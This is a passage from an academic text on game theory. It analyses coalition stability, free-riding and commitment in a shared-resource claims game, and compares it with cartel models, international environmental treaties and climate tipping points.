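Moreno and Wooders object that the strong test counts moves that would not themselves last. Their objection applies to (8, 8, 8) whenever p is between 0.5 and 0.75. Theorists who accept it still disagree about how durable a move has to be to count.

Semi-strong equilibrium uses a simpler standard than coalition-proofness. A joint move rules out an outcome if every member gains and no single member could then gain more by changing its own action, whatever smaller groups within the coalition could do. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) illustrates this with three pirates who share 300 coins. An equal split does not survive joint moves, because two pirates can turn on the third and get 150 each. But if each pirate can also betray a fellow conspirator and take all 300 coins, neither conspirator can trust the other, and the equal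 split becomes semi-strong.

In the claims game, a member can already betray its partners by claiming the room they have made. The threat of betrayal protects an innocent third party in the pirate example, but at (8, 8, 8) it protects an outcome that all three agents would like to leave. Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can make any Nash equilibrium semi-strong by adding suitable actions and payoffs, whether or not the equilibrium was good for the players, so semi-strong stability is not evidence that an outcome is desirable.

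For risky equilibria, the semi-strong and coalition-proof tests always agree. A profitable move must bring the total down to the safe level, and if no member gains by deviating from the new outcome on their own, no group of members does either.

Shinohara (2020), in *Coalitional equilibria in non-cooperative games with strategic substitutes*, uses the term "Nash stability" for the requirement that no member gains by a further move of its own. The paper examines games with strategic substitutes, in which a player's best reply falls or stays the same as the others do more. Private contributions to a public good often have this property, because each person needs to give less when others give more. Shinohara also assumes that a rise in other players' actions either always helps a player or always hurts it.

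Shinohara proves that every Nash equilibrium in such games survives coalition moves if only Nash-stable moves count. Suppose a coalition of contributors leaves an equilibrium and every member gains. Each member must then receive more from the others than before, so at least one must have raised its contribution. Because that member also receives more from the others, its best reply is to give no more than it originally did. It would therefore cut its contribution again, so the move would not be stable.

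The claims game lacks this property at one point. An agent's best claim falls by one unit for each extra unit that the others claim, except at its cut-off, where it jumps up by 6. At p = 0.4, where the cut-off is 14, a cut in the others' claims from 16 to 12 lowers the agent's best claim from 8 to 6. Because agents can respond to smaller claims by claiming less themselves, a group can leave some risky equilibria without a binding agreement. At p = 0.6, the cut-off is 9, so the same cut leaves the others' claims above it, and the agent's best claim rises from 8 to 12. The agent then responds to smaller claims by claiming more, as in Shinohara's games.

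Shinohara also considers a weaker condition, irreversibility, under which no member may want to switch back to its old action. The corresponding concept is near-strong equilibrium. In the claims game, every profitable move to safety meets this condition. A member that returned alone to its old claim of 8 would push the total above 18 and face the same gamble on 8 that it rejected by joining the move. So (8, 8, 8) fails the near-strong test at any p below 0.75, as it does the strong test.

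The appropriate condition depends on what a disloyal member can do. If agents can use the resource only at their old scale or at the reduced one, irreversibility is enough. If they can claim any amount, irreversibility does not cover the most tempting option, claiming more than they ever did before. Shinohara considers Nash stability the minimum requirement and doubts that weaker ones describe natural behaviour. That seems right for a model where agents can claim any amount.

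Ambrus (2006), in *Coalitional Rationalizability*, objects to coalition-proofness on other grounds. It allows only groups within the deviating coalition to deviate further, and Ambrus calls such restrictions on who can make agreements with whom debatable. Some games also have no coalition-proof equilibrium. In one of Ambrus's examples, an equilibrium is coalition-proof only because the players cannot settle on a stable agreement in another part of the game, even though every outcome there would be better for all of them.

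Ambrus instead lets players agree to avoid certain actions without settling exactly what each will do. This would not help the three agents at p = 0.6. Ambrus accepts only agreements that players want to keep when they expect the others to keep them. An agreement to claim no more than 6 each fails this condition, because an agent that believes the other two will claim 6 does best to claim 12.

The exact boundaries also need caution. In *Collusion Constrained Equilibrium*, Dutta, Levine and Modica (2016) study groups that choose the best plan their members will stick to, given what outsiders do. A tiny change in an outsider's behaviour can suddenly rule out the group's best plan, which leaves some games with no equilibrium. They consider this abruptness a flaw in the model, because real groups have only approximate beliefs about what others will do. In the claims game with p = 0.45, two agents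 can sustain a joint cut if the outsider claims 8.1 but not if it claims 8.2. Agents close to that boundary could easily misjudge which side they are on.

### Outsiders who raise their claims

Suppose two agents bind themselves, for instance by a contract with penalties, and publicly fix their claims at 5. This solves the problem of trust between them. But the outsider will still raise its claim to 14 if 14p is more than 8, that is, if p is above 4/7 (about 0.57).

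At p = 0.6, for example, the two cutters then expect 3 each, compared with 4.8 before the cut. The chance of collapse is unchanged, and the pair has handed 6 units to the outsider. In climate policy, economists call it carbon leakage when one group's cuts cause emissions to rise elsewhere. This example is an extreme case, because the outsider cancels the whole cut.

The pair can sometimes keep the outsider from reacting by leaving it more than 8 units. At p = 0.58, for example, the pair can cut their claims to just under 4.86 each, which leaves the outsider about 8.29 for certain, slightly more than its gamble is worth. Each member of the pair still does better than the 4.64 it expected at the start. This works up to a p of about 0.59. Paying the outsider only if it stays at 8 would cost the pair less, because an outsider that gambles would lose the payment but could still claim any extra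 units left to it. Such a payment would work up to p = 0.6, where the outsider's temptation and the pair's joint gain from safety both equal 0.4.

Agents that bind themselves first can also reverse the free-rider problem by leaving most of the reduction in claims to the outsider. At p = 0.4, an outsider will keep the total at 18 as long as the others claim less than 14. If two agents each bind themselves to slightly less than 7, they give up about 1 unit each, and the outsider's best reply is to cut its claim from 8 to about 4.

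However, being able to make binding commitments does not always make the outcome safer. Above p = 0.5, two agents that could bind themselves to any claims would do better to claim nearly 12 each and leave the third with almost nothing. At p = 0.6, this is worth about 7.2 to each of them, whereas the most they could secure without risk is 4.5 each. When p is above 0.5, binding agreements help remove the risk only if they allow members only to cut their claims.

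### What theorists assume about outsiders

The strong and coalition-proof tests both assume that outsiders keep their claims. Ambrus justifies this assumption for games where everyone moves secretly and at the same time, because outsiders who cannot find out what a coalition has done cannot base their choice on it. They may guess that a coalition has formed, but they will choose the same way whether or not it has. The assumption suits the claims game as Bochet and colleagues define it, with simultaneous claims, but suits a published treaty or an announced catch quota much less well.

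When coalitions act in public, it makes more sense to assume that outsiders play their best reply. Ambrus contrasts the secret-move approach with two other kinds of model. In those by Michael Chwe, Licun Xue and others, everyone can observe agreements. In those by Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra, members of a coalition can bind themselves, but different coalitions cannot bind each other. The pair that binds itself to claims of 5 fits Ray and Vohra's description. Its move succeeds up to p = 4/7 and backfires above that.

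In their 1990s work on cross-border pollution, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens made a third assumption about what happens when a coalition leaves an agreement among all the agents. They assumed that the remaining agents would stop cooperating altogether and that each would choose its own best reply. An agreement is in the gamma-core if no coalition would gain by leaving on those terms.

Suppose all three agents have agreed on (6, 6, 6) and p = 0.6. An agent that alone raised its claim to 12 would expect 7.2 if the others did nothing. If the others respond by going back to (8, 8, 8) with it, the agent that left expects only 4.8. A pair that left would expect 9.6 between them, instead of the 12 they get under the agreement. So nobody leaves, and the agreement holds at any p below 0.75, even though it is not a Nash equilibrium when p is above 0.5.

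This result depends on which risky equilibrium the group falls back to. At p = 0.6, (14, 5, 5) is also a risky equilibrium, and an agent that expected to be the one with 14 would leave, because its gamble would be worth 8.4.

One point in favour of the gamma assumption is that the response does not require anyone to act against its own interest. Each agent is making its best reply at (8, 8, 8), unlike an agent that carries out a threat to destroy the resource out of spite. But the agents left behind may do better by staying together. At p = 0.55, two agents that can bind themselves gain by cutting to 5 each, because a certain 5 is better than the 4.4 they expect at (8, 8, 8). The third agent then keeps a certain 8, which is better than the 6 it had under the agreement. A threat to disband is therefore not believable at p = 0.55, but it is at p = 0.7, where the remaining two would lose by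 cutting their claims alone to keep the resource safe.

The table gives the values of p, from 0.25 upwards, at which each move from (8, 8, 8) both benefits those who make it and lasts.

| Assumption | Two agents cut to 5, the third stays at 8 | All three cut to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Members keep their word and outsiders hold their claims | Below 0.625 | Below 0.75 |
| Members may raise their claims and outsiders hold theirs | Up to 5/11 (about 0.45) | Up to 0.5 |
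| Members keep their word and outsiders make their best reply | Up to 4/7 (about 0.57) | Below 0.75, since there are no outsiders |
| If anyone raises its claim, the group returns to (8, 8, 8) | Below 0.625 | Below 0.75 |

If members and outsiders are all free to raise their claims, a member is tempted to do so at a lower p than the outsider, because each member has 5 units to lose and the outsider has 8.

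### Claims that depend on other claims

The last row of the table requires agents to respond to each other, which they can't do if they all make fixed claims at the same time. They could instead submit rules that make their claims depend on the others' claims. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) analyses games of this kind, in which each player chooses a reaction function that specifies an action for every combination of the others' actions. An outcome can take effect only if it is a fixed point, where each player's action is the one its rule prescribes given the others' actions.

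Suppose agents claim whole units and each submits the same rule: claim 6 if both of the others claim 6, and otherwise claim 8. There are two fixed points, (6, 6, 6) and (8, 8, 8). When p is below 0.75, everyone prefers the first, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players expect the fixed point they all prefer. If one agent replaces its rule with a flat claim of 12, the other two claim 8 each under their rules, the total rises to 28 and everyone gets nothing. The agent's best claim other than 6 is 8, which has an expected payoff of 8p, less than 6. The safe outcome therefore holds whenever the group prefers it.

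Gudmundsson and Hougaard compare such rules to the trigger strategies that sustain cooperation in repeated games, where players punish a defection in later rounds. Under these rules, the punishment happens within a single round. One similar, older idea is Moshe Tennenholtz's program equilibrium of 2004, in which players submit programs that can respond to each other's programs. Reaction functions respond only to actions, which makes them easier to write, but a set of them may have several fixed points or none.

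Conditional rules can also sustain bad outcomes. Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that with three or more players, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium for some set of rules. They narrow the possibilities by looking for safe rules, which guarantee a player at least what it could secure whatever the others did. For public-good games, this and some further conditions single out the simple rule of investing the average of what the others invest, rounded down. In the claims game, every rule is safe in this sense, because the others can always claim so much that the resource collapses, so the most an agent can secure is zero.

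Conditional rules also don't determine which agents reduce their claims. Two agents could each promise to claim 5 as long as the other claims 5 and the outsider claims 8, and to claim 8 otherwise. The outsider could then claim 8, and at any p below 0.625, no agent would gain by changing its rule. The outsider would still be free-riding, although it would no longer raise its claim to 14, because the other two would go back to 8 and the resource would collapse.

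Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose to implement such commitments through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that nobody can change once they are in place. Players submit their rules and a deposit to a coordinating contract. The contract finds a fixed point, takes each player's contribution from that player's deposit and returns the rest.

This works most directly when the action is itself a payment. A contract can't withhold fish or emissions, so it would need a reliable measure of what each agent takes and a deposit that an agent forfeits if it takes too much. The deposit need not be large. At (6, 6, 6) with p = 0.6, an agent gains 1.2 units on average by raising its claim to 12, so a deposit worth more than that would deter it. At (5, 5, 8), the average gain for each cutter is 1.6 units. If the contract has to rely on the other agents' responses instead, it must detect the breach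 before they make their final claims.

The order in which agents commit also matters. If two agents have irrevocably promised to claim 6 only if the third does the same, the third gains nothing by refusing. But if the third has already bound itself to claim 8, the other two must either cut their own claims enough to make the total safe or stay at the risky total. They do better to cut their claims whenever p is below 0.625.

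## Theory: who joins the coalition and who stays out

An agent that binds itself to a claim of 8 before the others commit can leave them to pay for safety. If nobody can commit first, any of the three could end up as the outsider. To study who joins, economists add a first stage to the game in which each agent decides whether to join a coalition without knowing the others' decisions. The coalition then binds its members to the claims that maximize their total expected payoff, which they share equally. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, distinguishes free-riding by staying out of an agreement from free-riding by joining it and not complying. Because this coalition binds its members, an agent can free-ride only by staying out.

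### Stable membership

The usual test of membership comes from a model of price-fixing. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) considered an industry of n identical firms, k of which form a cartel that sets the price. Members hold back output to keep the price up. The other firms sell as much as they like at that price, so each earns more than a member. George Stigler had noticed the consequence in 1950, when he wrote that firms give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

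Let M(k) be a member's payoff when k agents have joined, and O(k) an outsider's. Membership is stable if

- O(k − 1) ≤ M(k), so that no member gains by leaving, and
- M(k + 1) ≤ O(k), so that no outsider gains by joining.

A firm that leaves makes the cartel smaller, which lowers the price. It therefore has to compare its present profit with O(k − 1), not with the higher profit O(k) that outsiders earn while it is still a member.

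In a numerical example by d'Aspremont and colleagues, the only stable cartel has three members whenever the industry has at least four firms. With ten firms, each earns a profit of 0.1250 under competition. A cartel of three raises this to 0.1279 for its members and 0.1308 for the other seven. A member would earn less by leaving (0.1275) and an outsider would earn less by joining (0.1302), so no firm has a reason to switch. If all ten joined, each would earn 0.1667, but any one firm could earn 0.1965 by leaving.

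A stable cartel always exists in this model. The proof starts with a cartel of one firm, which does at least as well as it would under competition. Outsiders then join one at a time until no outsider would gain by joining or none is left. After each firm joins, no member wants to leave, because all firms are alike and the newcomer has just preferred joining to staying out. The argument fails for an infinite number of negligibly small firms, because no single departure then affects the price.

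### Two members or three

This example of the claims game uses the same three risk-neutral agents at (8, 8, 8), with levels of 18 and 24, and assumes that an outsider keeps its claim of 8 whatever the coalition does.

When p is between 0.25 and 0.625, a coalition of two is stable. Each member receives a certain 5. If one left, the other would not pay for safety alone, and each would have only a probability p of receiving 8, which is worth less than a certain 5. The outsider receives a certain 8 and would get only 6 by joining. A coalition of three is not stable at these values of p, because any member could leave, let the other two pay, and receive 8 instead of 6.

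When p is between 0.625 and 0.75, two agents would lose by paying for safety without the third, so the move to safety ends if any member of the three-agent coalition leaves. No member can therefore free-ride on the other two. At p = 0.7, a member that left would exchange a certain 6 for a gamble worth 5.6, so all three stay.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups with equal claims, where a coalition that pays for safety is stable when it is the smallest profitable one. Ten agents at p = 0.5 need six members. With seven members, any one could leave without bringing the risk back, but with six, none could. Each of the six cuts its claim from 2.4 to 1.4, which is still more than the 1.2 it expected before, while the four outsiders keep 2.4 each.

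The group may also fail to form any coalition. Finus points out that having no agreement is always stable in this sense, because a single country that announces it will join makes no difference. The cartel model avoids this problem because even one firm can raise the price a little. In the claims game with p above 0.25, a coalition of one does nothing, so at least two agents have to join at once.

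If the outsider can respond, the pair can act alone only up to a lower p. A pair that claims 5 each is stable only up to p = 4/7, because above that the outsider would undo the cut. Between 4/7 and 0.75, only a coalition of three is stable. The pair can delay the switch to a coalition of three until p is about 0.589 by making deeper cuts.

At lower values of p, however, a pair that plans for the outsider's response can leave it only 6p/(1 − p), the smallest claim the outsider will keep to. The outsider would receive 6 by joining, so it gains by staying out only when 6p/(1 − p) is more than 6, which requires p to be above 0.5.

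| What happens outside the coalition | p at which two members are stable | p at which three members are stable |
|---|---|---|
| The outsider keeps its claim of 8 | 0.25 to 0.625 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| The outsider makes its best reply to a pair that claims 5 each | 0.25 to 4/7 | 4/7 to 0.75 |
| The outsider makes its best reply to a pair that has planned for it | 0.5 to about 0.589 | 0.25 to 0.5, and about 0.589 to 0.75 |

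The last row assumes that members can commit only to cuts, and can do so before the outsider chooses its claim. If the outsider can commit at the same time or earlier, the pair loses this advantage.

### Each agent wants the others to join

With the outsider's claim fixed and p = 0.5, any two of the three agents can form a stable coalition, and each agent would like to be the third. This is a version of the game of chicken, in which each player would give way if necessary but prefers that another does. *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, illustrates the game with two fishermen who earn 10 each and face an invasion of foreign trawlers. Lobbying the government for protection costs 4. If neither lobbies, each earns only 2. If one lobbies alone, he keeps 6 and the other keeps 10. If they share the cost, each keeps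 8. Each would lobby alone if the other refused, so sharing the cost is not an equilibrium.

The fishermen can do as well on average by tossing a coin to decide who lobbies. Neither gains by ignoring the result if he expects the other to follow it. The three agents could also draw lots to decide who stays out. Their payoffs of 5, 5 and 8 average 6, which is what each would get in a coalition of three, and the resulting coalition of two is stable.

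Without such a device, the group may fail to act. At p = 0.5, the game has an equilibrium in which each agent independently joins with probability one half. At least two agents then join only half the time, and each agent's expected payoff is 5 instead of 6.

*Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyses the general problem, in which each person either makes a fixed contribution or does not, and the group gets the good only if enough people contribute. It compares a version that refunds contributions when too few people make them with one that does not. In both, it is an equilibrium for exactly the efficient number to contribute. The refund makes contributing safer, and for every equilibrium without a refund in which people randomise, there is one with a refund in which more people contribute on average. But the refund can also add equilibria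 in which the good is not provided.

Joining a coalition in the claims game is like contributing with a refund, because a coalition too small to gain does not cut its claims. For example, at p = 0.7, one agent may join while the other two stay out. The lone member loses nothing, and the outcome would not change if just one of the others joined too. If the lone member had to cut its claim anyway, it would be better off staying out.

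Power and wealth affect who pays, though not always in the same direction. The economist Mancur Olson, whose 1965 book shaped the study of collective action, expected the member with the most at stake to provide the good. In FAO's account, a rich player that can commit first may instead refuse and leave a poorer one to pay. A large claimant in the claims game can't always do this. With claims of (10, 7, 7) and p = 0.6, every profitable coalition includes the large claimant, so the two smaller ones compete to stay out. If one of them joins the large claimant, the pair can cut their claims to 6.5 and 4.5, while the other small claimant keeps its claim of 7.

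### From cartels to environmental treaties

In the early 1990s, economists applied this approach to international pollution. A country that joins a treaty cuts its emissions to the level that is best for the members together, while an outsider pursues its own interest. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) found that coalitions can be both profitable for their members and stable against free-riding, but that such coalitions tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Scott Barrett's equally influential paper, *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements*, followed in 1994. *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) reports that these early papers concluded from particular examples that large, effective treaties do not emerge, especially when cooperation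 would bring large gains.

In one of Karp and Sakamoto's examples, each of 15 countries can emit up to one unit of pollution. A full unit benefits the emitter by 1 and harms every country, including the emitter, by 0.475. Two members acting in their joint interest will keep polluting, because each unit does them only 0.95 of combined harm. Three members will stop, because the combined harm rises to 1.425. A fourth country would give up a benefit of 1 to avoid 0.475 of harm, so it stays out. None of the three leaves, because the remaining two would start polluting again. Three is therefore the only stable size.

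Greater damage makes the stable coalition smaller here. If each unit did 0.6 of damage to every country, two members would be enough. Similarly, in the claims game, a group of ten gains more from safety at p = 0.3 than at p = 0.7, but needs four members rather than nine. But in Karp and Sakamoto's other example, where deeper cuts cost progressively more, the size of the stable coalition does not depend on the damage.

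A small coalition also achieves more in the safety game than in the pollution game. Four of the ten agents remove the whole risk for everyone when they pay for safety, whereas 12 of the 15 countries keep polluting after the other three stop.

### The free-riding-proof core

Many public goods come in any quantity, so that a group has to settle how much to provide as well as who contributes. For these cases, Furusawa and Konishi (2011), in *Contributing or Free-Riding?*, proposed the free-riding-proof core. They define it in three steps:

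1. For any group of contributors S, find the amount of the good, a*(S), that maximises the members' total benefit minus the cost.
2. Keep a division of the resulting surplus only if no part of the group could do better by providing the good alone and no member could do better by leaving. The second requirement is u_i ≥ v_i(a*(S without i)), where u_i is the member's payoff and v_i is its benefit from what the others would provide once it had left.
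3. Compare the outcomes that remain for all possible groups. Discard an outcome if another group has one that benefits at least one of its own members and hurts none of them.

In their example, four players value each unit of the good at 11, 5, 3 and 1, and providing *a* units costs *a*²/2. A group then provides a number of units equal to the sum of its members' values, and its surplus is half the square of that number. All four together would provide 20 units, for a surplus of 200. But if the player with value 11 left, the other three would provide 9 units, and that player would receive 99 without paying anything. The others could get 75, 51 and 19 respectively by being the only one to leave. These payoffs add up to 244, so no division of the 200 gives every player enough to stay.

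The group {11, 5, 1} holds together. It provides 17 units for a surplus of 144.5, and its members would need 66, 60 and 16 to stay, or 142 in all. The player with value 3 stays out and receives 51. If that player replaced the one with value 1, the group would provide 19 units, but the members' payoffs from leaving would rise to a total of 206, more than the surplus of 180.5. A player with a small stake can be easier to include than one with a larger stake, because its contribution adds less to what others would get by leaving.

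The core also contains some outcomes in which only the players with values 5 and 3 contribute. They provide 8 units, and the player with value 11 receives 88 as an outsider. It could get at most 73 in any group whose outcome survives the second step, so it has no reason to join. If the players chose individual contributions without forming a group, the player with value 11 would provide 11 units alone. Being able to commit to staying out can therefore reduce the amount of the good provided.

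The free-riding-proof core is never empty. A lone contributor always passes the second step, because nobody would provide anything if it left. The third step therefore always has at least one outcome to consider. Furusawa and Konishi prove that a group whose outcome displaces another's must provide more of the good, which benefits outsiders too. Each replacement therefore makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, so replacements cannot form a cycle that eliminates every outcome.

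The outcome is usually inefficient because a larger group provides more of the good, which makes leaving more attractive. If all players in the example valued the good equally, no group of more than two could hold together, however many players there were. Furusawa and Konishi also divide the same total demand among more and more players, so that each has a smaller stake. The amount provided then shrinks towards zero because each player's departure makes less difference.

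In the claims game, the step-two requirement gives the same answer as stable membership. When p is below 0.625 and outsiders keep their claims, each of three members could get 8 by leaving, or 24 in all, but they have only 18 to share. At p = 0.7 each could expect only 5.6 by leaving, or 16.8 in all, so the three can stay together. The outcome is efficient in both cases, because when one member leaves, the other two pay for the same amount of safety as three would.

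### Members who foresee further departures

In d'Aspremont and colleagues' test, a member considering leaving assumes that the rest of the coalition will stay together. Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg (2022), in *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, call this assumption myopic and argue that it makes leaving look more attractive than it is. The countries in their model predict which further departures would follow and ignore any that would not last. Vosooghi and colleagues find the stable sizes by working upwards from the smallest self-enforcing coalition.

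The 15 polluting countries illustrate the effect if one coalition can form and a departure leads others to leave until no remaining member wants to. A coalition of three is stable, as before. A member would leave a coalition of four, because the other three would carry on, and a member would also leave a coalition of five. But a departure from a coalition of six would set off others until three members remained. The first to leave would gain 1 from polluting but lose 1.425 from the three extra units of pollution, so no member leaves. By the same reasoning, coalitions of nine, twelve and all fifteen are stable.

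Vosooghi and colleagues analyze coalitions in a model of economic growth and climate change. In a simplified version with very patient policymakers and fewer than 78 countries, the size of each coalition is a Tribonacci number, from a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three. Simulations with more realistic energy use also produce much larger coalitions than the myopic test does, and several coalitions can coexist. These results show that large coalitions can hold once they exist. But a coalition of three is also stable in the 15-country example, so foresight alone does not produce large ones.

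Foresight deters free-riding only if an agent expects its departure to lead to others that reduce what it receives. That does not happen in the claims game with fixed outsiders. If ten agents at p = 0.5 have all joined and one leaves, others may follow until six are left. Those six still pay for all the safety, so the first to leave keeps its 2.4 units.

### Transfers

Carraro and Siniscalco found that members can enlarge a coalition with transfers financed from their own gains, but only if at least some countries commit themselves. An example from Furusawa and Konishi shows why commitment is needed. The group {11, 5, 1} has a surplus of 144.5, and the outsider with value 3 receives 51. If the outsider joined, the surplus would rise to 200. The three members could promise it slightly more than 51 and still have almost 149 for themselves, which is more than they have now. But the amounts that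 each of the three could then get by leaving alone, while the rest stayed, add up to 193. However they divided the 149, at least one of them would gain by leaving unless something held it in the coalition.

With three agents in the claims game, a transfer can also replace membership. At p = 0.7, two agents would lose by cutting their claims to 5 each. The third could keep its claim of 8 and promise them 1.5 units between them if they made the cut. They would then have 5.75 each and the third would have 6.5, all more than the 5.6 each expects at the risky total. The third agent formally stays outside the coalition but compensates its members for part of what they give up. At p = 0.5 it has no reason to offer a transfer, because the other two will cut their claims without one.

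When countries differ, transfers can also compensate members that would otherwise lose. Finus reports simulations of a climate model with twelve world regions in which no coalition is stable without transfers if any region may join. China, for example, has to make a large share of the emissions cuts because it can make them cheaply, but it gains relatively little from lower global emissions. If members divide the gains in proportion to their emissions, a coalition of the United States, China, Central and Eastern Europe and the energy exporters becomes stable. It raises global welfare from $1,960 billion to $3,418 billion, compared with $6,031 billion under full cooperation. Dividing the gains equally or by population supports coalitions that achieve less.

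Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues, in *Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, likewise found that even well-designed transfers could not stabilise a coalition of all countries, although they could support smaller ones. The simulated damages and costs are uncertain, but the limit on transfers does not depend on their exact values. A coalition cannot give every member as much as it would get by leaving if those amounts add up to more than the coalition has.

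### Clauses that void a small agreement

Another way to discourage staying out is to make the agreement void unless a minimum number of agents join. Suppose the three agents at p = 0.5 sign a treaty that sets claims of 6 each but is void unless all of them take part. An agent that stays out then faces a gamble worth 4 instead of receiving a certain 8, so all three join. The clause also ends the waiting game. Joining brings 6 instead of 4 if the other two join and makes no difference otherwise, so no agent gains by holding back.

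Like any threat to disband, the clause may not be credible, because the others may do better by going ahead. At p = 0.5, if one of three agents stays out, the other two would gain by signing a new treaty between themselves, and an agent that foresees this will refuse to join. The threat is credible only when p is at least 0.625, but at those values all three would join without the clause. In a group of ten at p = 0.5, a minimum of six members is credible and may help them coordinate, but a minimum of ten is not. Karp and Sakamoto attribute the general point to Barrett, who argued in 2003 that countries will not punish a defector by abandoning an agreement if doing so harms themselves.

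Free-riding is less attractive if the remaining signatories cannot sign a second treaty, as when they have made irrevocable conditional promises, but this is hard to arrange between sovereign countries. A replacement treaty may also take time. Karp and Sakamoto describe a model by Kovac and Schmidt in which a defection delays a long-term agreement, which harms everyone. The delay discourages free-riding even though no country can commit itself. It deters less when it does less harm, so an agent at p = 0.5 that expects the other two to sign a new treaty quickly will still prefer to wait.

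Agreements can also restrict who may join. In Finus's simulations, three coalitions become stable if existing members must agree unanimously to admit a newcomer. This rule keeps out regions that would gain a lot by joining but would make membership unprofitable for others. The rule makes no difference in the claims game with three identical agents when the outsider keeps its claim of 8, because the outsider already enjoys safety and doesn't want to join.

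### How a large coalition can last

Karp and Sakamoto reply differently to the credibility objection, arguing that members might abandon a small agreement because they expect to negotiate a better one. In their model, countries meet every period and can make no promises beyond it. They start with the coalition from the previous period. If any country wants to reopen talks, that coalition dissolves and one of the possible stable coalitions forms at random. All countries share beliefs about how likely each one is.

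If countries are patient enough, stable coalitions can come in two sizes. Small ones form and dissolve in the next period, because their members hope to do better or to become free riders. A large one lasts indefinitely once formed. If a member leaves, the others find the remaining coalition too small to keep and reopen talks, which may produce only a small coalition. The member that left gains for one period and then risks a long run of poor outcomes.

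For the 15 polluting countries, leaving a large coalition brings an immediate gain of 0.525 (1 − 0.475). Coalitions of any size from six to all fifteen can last if countries value a payoff in the next period at more than 0.525 times the same payoff now. More severe damage makes these coalitions easier to sustain, the reverse of its effect in the single-period game.

Beliefs must fall within a range that Karp and Sakamoto call "sober optimism". If countries think new talks will probably succeed, they lose little by leaving a large coalition. If they think success is almost impossible, they settle for a coalition that is too small. Even with suitable beliefs, success may take a long time. In the example with rising costs, countries that value the next period at 0.6 of the present can sustain a coalition of only five, and each round of talks must have at most a 0.5 percent chance of producing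 it. To sustain a coalition of all fifteen, countries must value the next period at more than 0.861 of the present. At some levels of patience, the first example also has an equilibrium in which no coalition ever exceeds three members, and the model does not determine which equilibrium countries will reach.

The claims game does not fit Karp and Sakamoto's assumptions, because extra members add nothing to the total payoff once the group is safe. But a similar argument works if talks can fail altogether. Suppose p = 0.5 and all three agents have agreed on 6 each. One leaves and receives 8 while the other two pay for safety. In the next period, these two dissolve the coalition and reopen talks. Each round of talks either restores the agreement among all three or fails, in which case each agent claims 8 and expects 4.

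If the agents value the next period at 0.9 of the present one, no member gains by leaving when each round of talks has at most a 44 percent chance of success. If one member left, the other two would dissolve the coalition if that chance were above about 9 percent, because they would expect more from new talks than from staying together and getting 5 each in every period. Between 9 and 44 percent, all three therefore stay, even though any two of them would gain by paying for safety without the third.

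## Theory: how a tipping point changes the size of stable coalitions

In the example of 15 polluting countries, only three stop polluting, because each unit of pollution does the same limited harm whatever the total. A country that stays out suffers little from its own emissions. A tipping point could change this, since one country's departure might then cause a collapse that harms it more than it gains by leaving. Results from models with tipping points range from full cooperation among any number of countries to almost none.

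### A known threshold

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, added a threshold to the standard treaty model. Each of n countries chooses how far to cut its emissions, q_i, and the cuts add up to Q. Every unit that anyone cuts slows gradual climate change, which is worth 1 to each country. A cut of q_i costs the country that makes it q_i²/2. If the total falls short of a threshold A, every country also suffers a catastrophic loss D. Country i's payoff is therefore

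- Q − q_i²/2 if Q ≥ A,
- Q − q_i²/2 − D if Q < A.

(Barrett's version has separate parameters for benefits and costs, both set to 1 here.)

If there were no threshold, a country acting alone would cut 1 unit, and countries acting together would cut n units each. Suppose that the threshold requires more than that. If the countries share the cuts equally, each must cut A/n. The group gains by doing so if

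D ≥ ½(A/n − n)².

A single country will do its part, given that the others do theirs, only if

D ≥ ½(A/n − 1)².

With 20 countries and a threshold of 600, each must cut 30 units. A country that cut only 1 would save 449.5 in costs and lose 29 in benefits from slower climate change, so it would gain 420.5 before counting the catastrophe. It does its part if the loss from the catastrophe is at least 420.5. The group as a whole gains by avoiding any loss of 50 or more.

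If the loss exceeds 420.5, the countries only have to coordinate. They could still end up in a bad equilibrium, where each cuts 1 unit because it expects the others to do the same, but a treaty can steer them to the one that prevents the catastrophe. Barrett assumes that members commit to their cuts before outsiders choose. If the loss is 500 and one country leaves, the other 19 can cut slightly less and leave it to cover the shortfall. The country that left would cut up to 32.6 units to prevent the catastrophe, more than the 30 it would have cut as a member. Agents in the claims game gain the same advantage when they commit first.

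Free-riding returns when the loss from catastrophe is between 50 and 420.5. A country would stay in the treaty if its departure caused the catastrophe and the loss were at least 211.5. But at those losses, the other 19 would rather cut more than let the catastrophe happen, so the threat of catastrophe is not credible. Barrett concluded that cooperation fails completely in this example and that smaller coalitions could not do better.

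### Coalitions that are just large enough

Wagener and de Zeeuw (2021), in *Stable Partial Cooperation in Managing Systems with Tipping Points*, found that smaller coalitions can close much of this gap. They use the usual two-stage game, in which countries first decide whether to join, and then the coalition and the outsiders choose their actions at the same time.

An appendix applies this game to Barrett's model. To prevent the catastrophe, an outsider will cut up to 1 + √(2D) units. A member of a coalition of k countries will cut up to k + √(2D) units, because the coalition counts the benefits to all its members.

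Suppose the loss is 290 in the 20-country example. Acting separately, the countries would cut at most 502 units in total, well short of 600. A coalition of ten would raise that maximum to 592 and a coalition of eleven to 612, so eleven members are enough. In the equilibrium that Wagener and de Zeeuw describe, each member cuts 34.5 units and gets a payoff of 4.9, while each outsider cuts 24.5 units and gets 299.9.

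Outsiders do far better than members, but a member cannot get an outsider's payoff by leaving, because the remaining ten would fail to prevent the catastrophe and the leaver would end up with −180.5. As in the claims game, the stable coalition is the smallest one that can achieve its goal. By the paper's formula, coalitions of up to 15 of the 20 countries are stable, which covers losses down to about 171.

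Their main model concerns pollution that builds up in a natural system such as a lake. If total emissions are at most 1, the stock of pollution settles at the level of total emissions. Above 1, the system tips and the stock jumps by another 0.9. Each of ten agents receives the logarithm of its own emissions minus w times the square of the stock, where w is the weight it places on damage.

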